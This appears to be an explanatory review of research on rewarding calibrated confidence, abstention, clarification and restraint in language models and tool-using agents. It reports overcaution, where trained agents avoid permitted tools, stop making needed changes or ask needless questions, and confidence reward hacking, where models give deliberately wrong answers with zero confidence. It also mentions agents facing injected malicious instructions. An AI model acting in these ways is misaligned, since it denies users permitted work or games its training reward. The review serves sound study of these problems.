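A right-or-wrong reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It combines a reward for being right with the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

As before, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence.

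Suppose an assistant has two candidate dates for the March payment. There is a 60% chance that it arrived on 4 March and a 30% chance that it arrived on 9 March. These are the average rewards:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 March | 95% | 0.24 |
| 9 March | 30% | 0.09 |
| 9 March | 95% | −0.33 |
| A date that is certainly wrong | 0% | 0 |

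An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states its confidence accurately, and less if it doesn't. Damani and colleagues prove that the best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state confidence in it accurately.

In *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an MIT EECS article about the RLCR research, Damani says that standard training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty or say I don't know". RLCR adds an incentive to express uncertainty but, like Xuan and colleagues' preferred reward for search agents, still favours guessing over replying "I don't know".

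The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no earlier preference training, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They had removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other datasets: accuracy | Six other datasets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
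| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR also improved AUC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. When the researchers trained the model on maths problems instead, ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward, and accuracy was almost the same.

The RLCR prompt also includes an instruction to analyse uncertainty before stating confidence, which might have helped without any change in the reward. To test this, Damani and colleagues added the analysis to the ordinary model and removed it from the RLCR model. The ordinary model's ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the RLCR model's rose only to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

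An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. A reward of the same form roughly halved the accuracy of the small search agent that Xuan and colleagues trained. One possible reason is that $p^2$ rises slowly when $p$ is small. Improving an answer's chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the average right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to the RLCR reward, so a weak model gets little extra reward for becoming more accurate.

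### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided that risk by training only the model's stated confidence. The model writes an answer, which the training treats as fixed, and then states its confidence, $q$. The reward is $\ln q$ if the answer is right and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong.

This logarithmic score also favours accurate confidence, but it punishes near-certain errors much more than the Brier score does. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence scores −0.61 on average, while stating 95% scores −2.11. The researchers capped the confidence used in the score just short of complete certainty, because $\ln 0$ is negative infinity.

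They took Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preference data, and trained it further on the factual questions in TriviaQA. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Before this further training, the model mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10, but afterwards it used more of the scale. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M and PPO-C, which don't use the correct answers in training, had ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36 on the same test.

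Later training can therefore correct an assistant's overconfidence without repeating its preference stage. The improvement varied across new subjects. ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, although AUC there rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

### When a wrong answer pays better

The logarithmic score is safe in *Rewarding Doubt* because the model can't change its answer to suit its confidence. If the reward also shaped the answer, the model could earn the maximum by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking.

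Let $f(q)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $q$, and $g(q)$ the reward for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$E(q,p) = p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q)$$

A good scheme must make this highest when $q = p$, so that accurate confidence pays. It must also ensure that the best available reward never falls as $p$ rises, or else a worse answer could earn more. Tan and colleagues prove that if a smooth reward already favours accurate confidence, it meets this further requirement when

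$$f(0) \ge g(0)$$

In other words, a right answer with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer with almost no confidence. The researchers tested several rewards on Qwen 2.5 3B, using a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed:

| Reward | Right answer, zero confidence | Wrong answer, zero confidence | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
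| Right or wrong only | 1 | 0 | 63% | 21% |
| RLCR | 0 | 0 | 63% | 20% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | −1 | 0 | 53% | 10% |
| Right-or-wrong plus logarithmic score | −∞ | 0 | 20% | 2% |
| Logarithmic score only | −∞ | 0 | 0% | 0% |

RLCR only just meets the condition. With the penalty doubled, a date that has a 30% chance of being right scores $0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = -0.12$ on average, while a deliberately wrong date given with zero confidence scores 0. The wrong answer also scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, which explains why accuracy fell most on hard questions.

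A reward that can be hacked doesn't always lead to hacking. Doubling the penalty made almost no difference on one maths dataset but cut accuracy to nearly zero on another.

Some of the answers marked wrong were "Unknown" with zero confidence. That would be the right reply to a question about a private payment with no records, so not all of the lost accuracy is a fault. But on the maths dataset where accuracy collapsed, the model could otherwise solve about half of the easy problems. A better reward would give abstention an explicit value, so that a model abstains only when its chance of being right is too low.

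RLCR is closely related to such rewards. Suppose a model takes Kalai and colleagues' test at every possible penalty and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds the threshold $t$. If each version of the test is weighted by $2(1-t)$, the model's average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Confidence scores can therefore stand in for a range of decisions about whether to answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

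Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether models would abstain if a prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave 11 frontier models questions on maths, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering makes sense only if a model is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even with error rates above 10%.

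The four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, though not enough. Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none is therefore too strong.

Their alternative, Reinforced Hesitation, uses Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule as the training reward. If a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, the model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 91% for a penalty of 10.

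On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a small model trained with no penalty got about 15% wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, abstaining on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one stage of training, then fell back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

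The results for a larger model on competition maths problems show the cost of caution more clearly:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 avoided about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven right answers for each wrong one avoided. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

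No single penalty suits every situation, so the researchers also trained one model with the penalty stated in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models trained separately for each penalty. This is a serious limitation for agents, because a mistake can be nearly harmless at one step and very harmful at the next. An agent trained with one fixed penalty could be too hesitant to open a ledger or too ready to send a payment.

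### Confidence in the whole task

The methods above score one answer at a time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the Brier reward to an agent that takes many actions. At each step, a Qwen2.5-7B agent states its confidence that the whole task will succeed. Once the task ends, training compares each stated confidence with the outcome.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning how often the agent fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because the agent succeeded at only a fifth of its tasks. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would therefore have an ECE near zero.

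After training, the share of steps that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66% among the 10% of early steps in which the agent was most confident. A control trained only to state its confidence in the right format didn't improve.

The gain came from identifying hard tasks at the first step instead of after some feedback. In ALFWorld, the agent didn't get better at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In TextWorld, a similar environment, it improved at this only in the first few steps. In the payment example, such an agent might rate invoice reconciliation as error-prone from the start, yet still fail to detect that it had guessed the meaning of `payment_date`.

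Better confidence estimates also didn't raise the ALFWorld agents' success rates, which stayed between 19% and 20% because the training gave them no option to stop or ask for help. A developer would have to add a rule that uses these estimates, such as handing over any task where the agent's confidence is below 30%.

### Preferring trajectories that break no rule

Other training targets the actions themselves. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a program called a gate to judge them by checking each tool call against a written policy. Companies already use such gates to block forbidden calls. Yu used one to label an agent's own trajectories, so the method needed no human preferences.

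The agent, based on Qwen3-8B, handled banking, travel and office tasks in which some of the text it read contained malicious instructions. Preferred trajectories completed the task without breaking a rule. Yu cut each rejected trajectory off just after the call that broke a rule, so that DPO would focus on that call.

Yu also trained versions with other kinds of rejected trajectory. All of them used the same preferred trajectories, starting model and algorithm.

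| Rejected trajectories | Share that broke a rule | Test runs that broke a rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| None (fine-tuned on preferred trajectories) | | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Failures that broke no rule | 0% | 31.9% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 45.1% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 40.2% |
| Trajectories that broke a rule | 100% | 10.3% | 39.9% |

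Training the agent to prefer successful trajectories over failed ones did not improve compliance when the failed ones broke no rules. The more often the rejected trajectories included violations, the fewer violations the trained agent committed. The datasets differed in size, but the best one worked just as well when Yu cut it from 113 pairs to 73, the size of the smallest.

This is strong evidence that preference data affect what agents do as well as what they say. But the same gate supplied the labels and measured the violations, so the agent could have learned the gate's mistakes along with the policy. For example, the gate wrongly refused some changes that users had requested.

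### What a broader preference dataset would contain

A broader dataset would credit caution when the situation calls for it and penalise it otherwise. Each pair in which caution wins would have a mirror pair, with a similar request and similar responses, in which caution loses because the answer was available or the action was safe. For the payment example, the dataset might include these:

| Behaviour | Caution wins | Mirror pair, where caution loses |
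|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | The files have no record of the payment. "I found no confirmation" beats "It arrived on 4 March." | The bank statement shows the payment. "It arrived on 4 March" beats "I can't confirm that." |
| Asking | Two suppliers fit the request. "Which supplier?" beats picking one. | Only one supplier was due a payment. Answering beats "Which supplier?" |
| Citing evidence | The answer depends on a bank record. Citing it beats giving the date alone. | The user asks for a one-line reminder of a date already confirmed. The date alone beats a list of documents. |
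| Seeking approval | The payment failed. "Shall I send it again?" beats sending it. | The user has already approved a second payment. Sending it beats asking again. |

The judge would need to see the bank record, the user's earlier instructions and what each action would change. Without these, the two columns would look alike and the judge would have to guess.

In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built part of such a dataset by taking requests that a given tool could handle and using an AI model to create two variants of each. One variant left out a detail the tool needed, so the right response was to ask for it. The other asked for something related that the tool couldn't do, so the right response was to admit this. The preferred response was a tool call in 4,500 pairs, a question in 3,000, and an admission in another 3,000. They made tool calls the preferred response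 more often to keep the model from becoming too conservative, and added pairs that contrasted correct calls with faulty ones.

They trained versions of the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The last two measures below come from BFCL, a standard test of tool use.

| | Ordinary tool training | With new examples to imitate | With new preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right kind of response | 49.1% | 68.2% | 70.0% |
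| Chose a tool call when it had no tools | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Avoided irrelevant tools | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
| Made correct tool calls | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |

The preference pairs taught restraint without making the model worse at calling tools, but a smaller model's correct calls fell from 57.9% to 54.0%. The model with ordinary training had no preference stage for tool use, so the comparison shows that pairs with varied right answers help, but not that they help more than the same number of pairs in which a tool call is always the preferred answer.

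A large dataset can still cover a narrow range of behaviour. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch and Rossgoderer, 2026) released about 4.5 million preference pairs for tool use, with rejected responses based on errors that models make when calling tools. Such pairs can teach an agent to call tools correctly, but to teach it when not to call one, some pairs must include a preferred response that makes no call.

### Why one-sided pairs teach over-asking

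Suppose a reward model learns to add $w$ points for asking any question and another $v$ points if the request lacks essential information. A question that asks for missing essential information then scores $w+v$ points more than a direct answer, and a needless question scores $w$ points more.

If the dataset contains only requests with a real gap, training pushes $w+v$ up. It can do this by raising $w$, which also rewards needless questions, and no pair in the data penalises them. Mirror pairs push $w$ below zero, so the model has to raise $v$ to fit both kinds of pair, which means learning to recognise when information is missing.

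Including some mirror pairs isn't enough if the model can't tell their situations apart. Suppose it can't, and questions win three pairs in four. It then learns to score any question $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, above the alternative. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of asking by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, so the agent asks almost every time.

Yu's results show a similar effect for restraint. Every rejected trajectory in the main dataset broke a rule, so none was rejected because the agent had held back needlessly. After training, the agent avoided whole tools, even when the policy allowed them. Permitted calls to send money fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 test runs. The agent completed 16.7% of travel tasks, down from 33.3%, and no longer completed any that required it to change something.

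In a separate test of airline customer service, preference training on violations stopped the agent from making changes in any of 60 simulated conversations. It still passed 31.7% of them, presumably because some requests call for no change. A developer who checked only for violations would have found none and missed the agent's failure to make necessary changes.

Yu argues that an agent must see guarded actions in both permitted and forbidden contexts to learn when they are allowed. That may not be enough, since the agent stopped creating calendar events for travellers even though its training runs included 25 legitimate examples. Rebalancing the rejected trajectories raised overall completion but didn't improve it on travel tasks. Preference pairs that rank a permitted action above needless restraint would be a more direct remedy, but Yu didn't test them.

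### The cost of too much caution

Labels based on later turns and rewards for relevant questions can make models ask more, so developers also need to measure needless questions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of agents' side effects, measures both needless questions and changes made before asking. On ambiguous tasks, agents made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs. On clear tasks, the rate of needless questions ranged from 2.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest completion rate on clear tasks (94.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest (81.4%), but part of this relationship arises because the benchmark counts a question as needless only if the task fails.

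Changing the prompt mostly trades needless questions for unstated guesses, or the reverse. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-science agents, a permissive prompt led agents to ask more questions on both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. A conservative prompt greatly reduced needless questions, but agents then often chose an interpretation of an ambiguous task without telling the user. Most of the needless questions were about style, repeated information the agent already had, or asked for guidance outside the task.

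Training can improve an agent's judgement of when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a method that made an agent ask for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decide correctly whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, vague and clear. Methods that produced similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how often that decision was correct, so a rise in questions alone is little evidence that training worked.

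Training a model to ask for clarification also needn't make it interrupt constantly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a model by rewarding its clarifying questions according to how much useful information they produced. On ordinary factual questions, the model asked for clarification 5.6% of the time in TriviaQA and 9.4% in a set of Google searches, far less often than on ambiguous questions. Some searches are ambiguous, so some of those requests were warranted. When made to answer directly, the model did about as well as before training.

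### How far the lessons carry

Training in one kind of caution doesn't reliably produce another. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose tools with more access than they need, such as one that reads a whole workspace to answer a question about a calendar. They first tried an existing method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. After this training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters refused 85.8% of harmful requests, up from 21.6%, but its use of needlessly powerful tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%.

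Training agents specifically to avoid powerful tools they didn't need worked better. Yang and colleagues used a reward that ranked trajectories, with success through limited tools at the top and an immediate jump to a powerful tool near the bottom. For Qwen3-8B, needless use of powerful tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. But the limited tools were always sufficient in the test, apart from temporary errors, so the result doesn't show whether the agent would still use a powerful tool when it needed one.

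Restraint carried over to related tasks. When Yu trained an agent only on banking and travel tasks, its violation rate on office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%, almost as low as when it was trained on office tasks too. Most of the improvement came from tools that the office and travel tasks shared.

The trained models with a stated size had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller in the frontier models that power most commercial agents. Those models may also have already been trained with similar rewards.

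The most direct test of the original claim would train otherwise identical agents on narrow and broad preference data and compare their actions, but none of these studies does this. Yu's experiment comes closest because it keeps the preferred trajectories fixed and changes what the agent learns to reject. But it measures whether an agent breaks rules under attack, not whether it acts on a guess about an ordinary payment.
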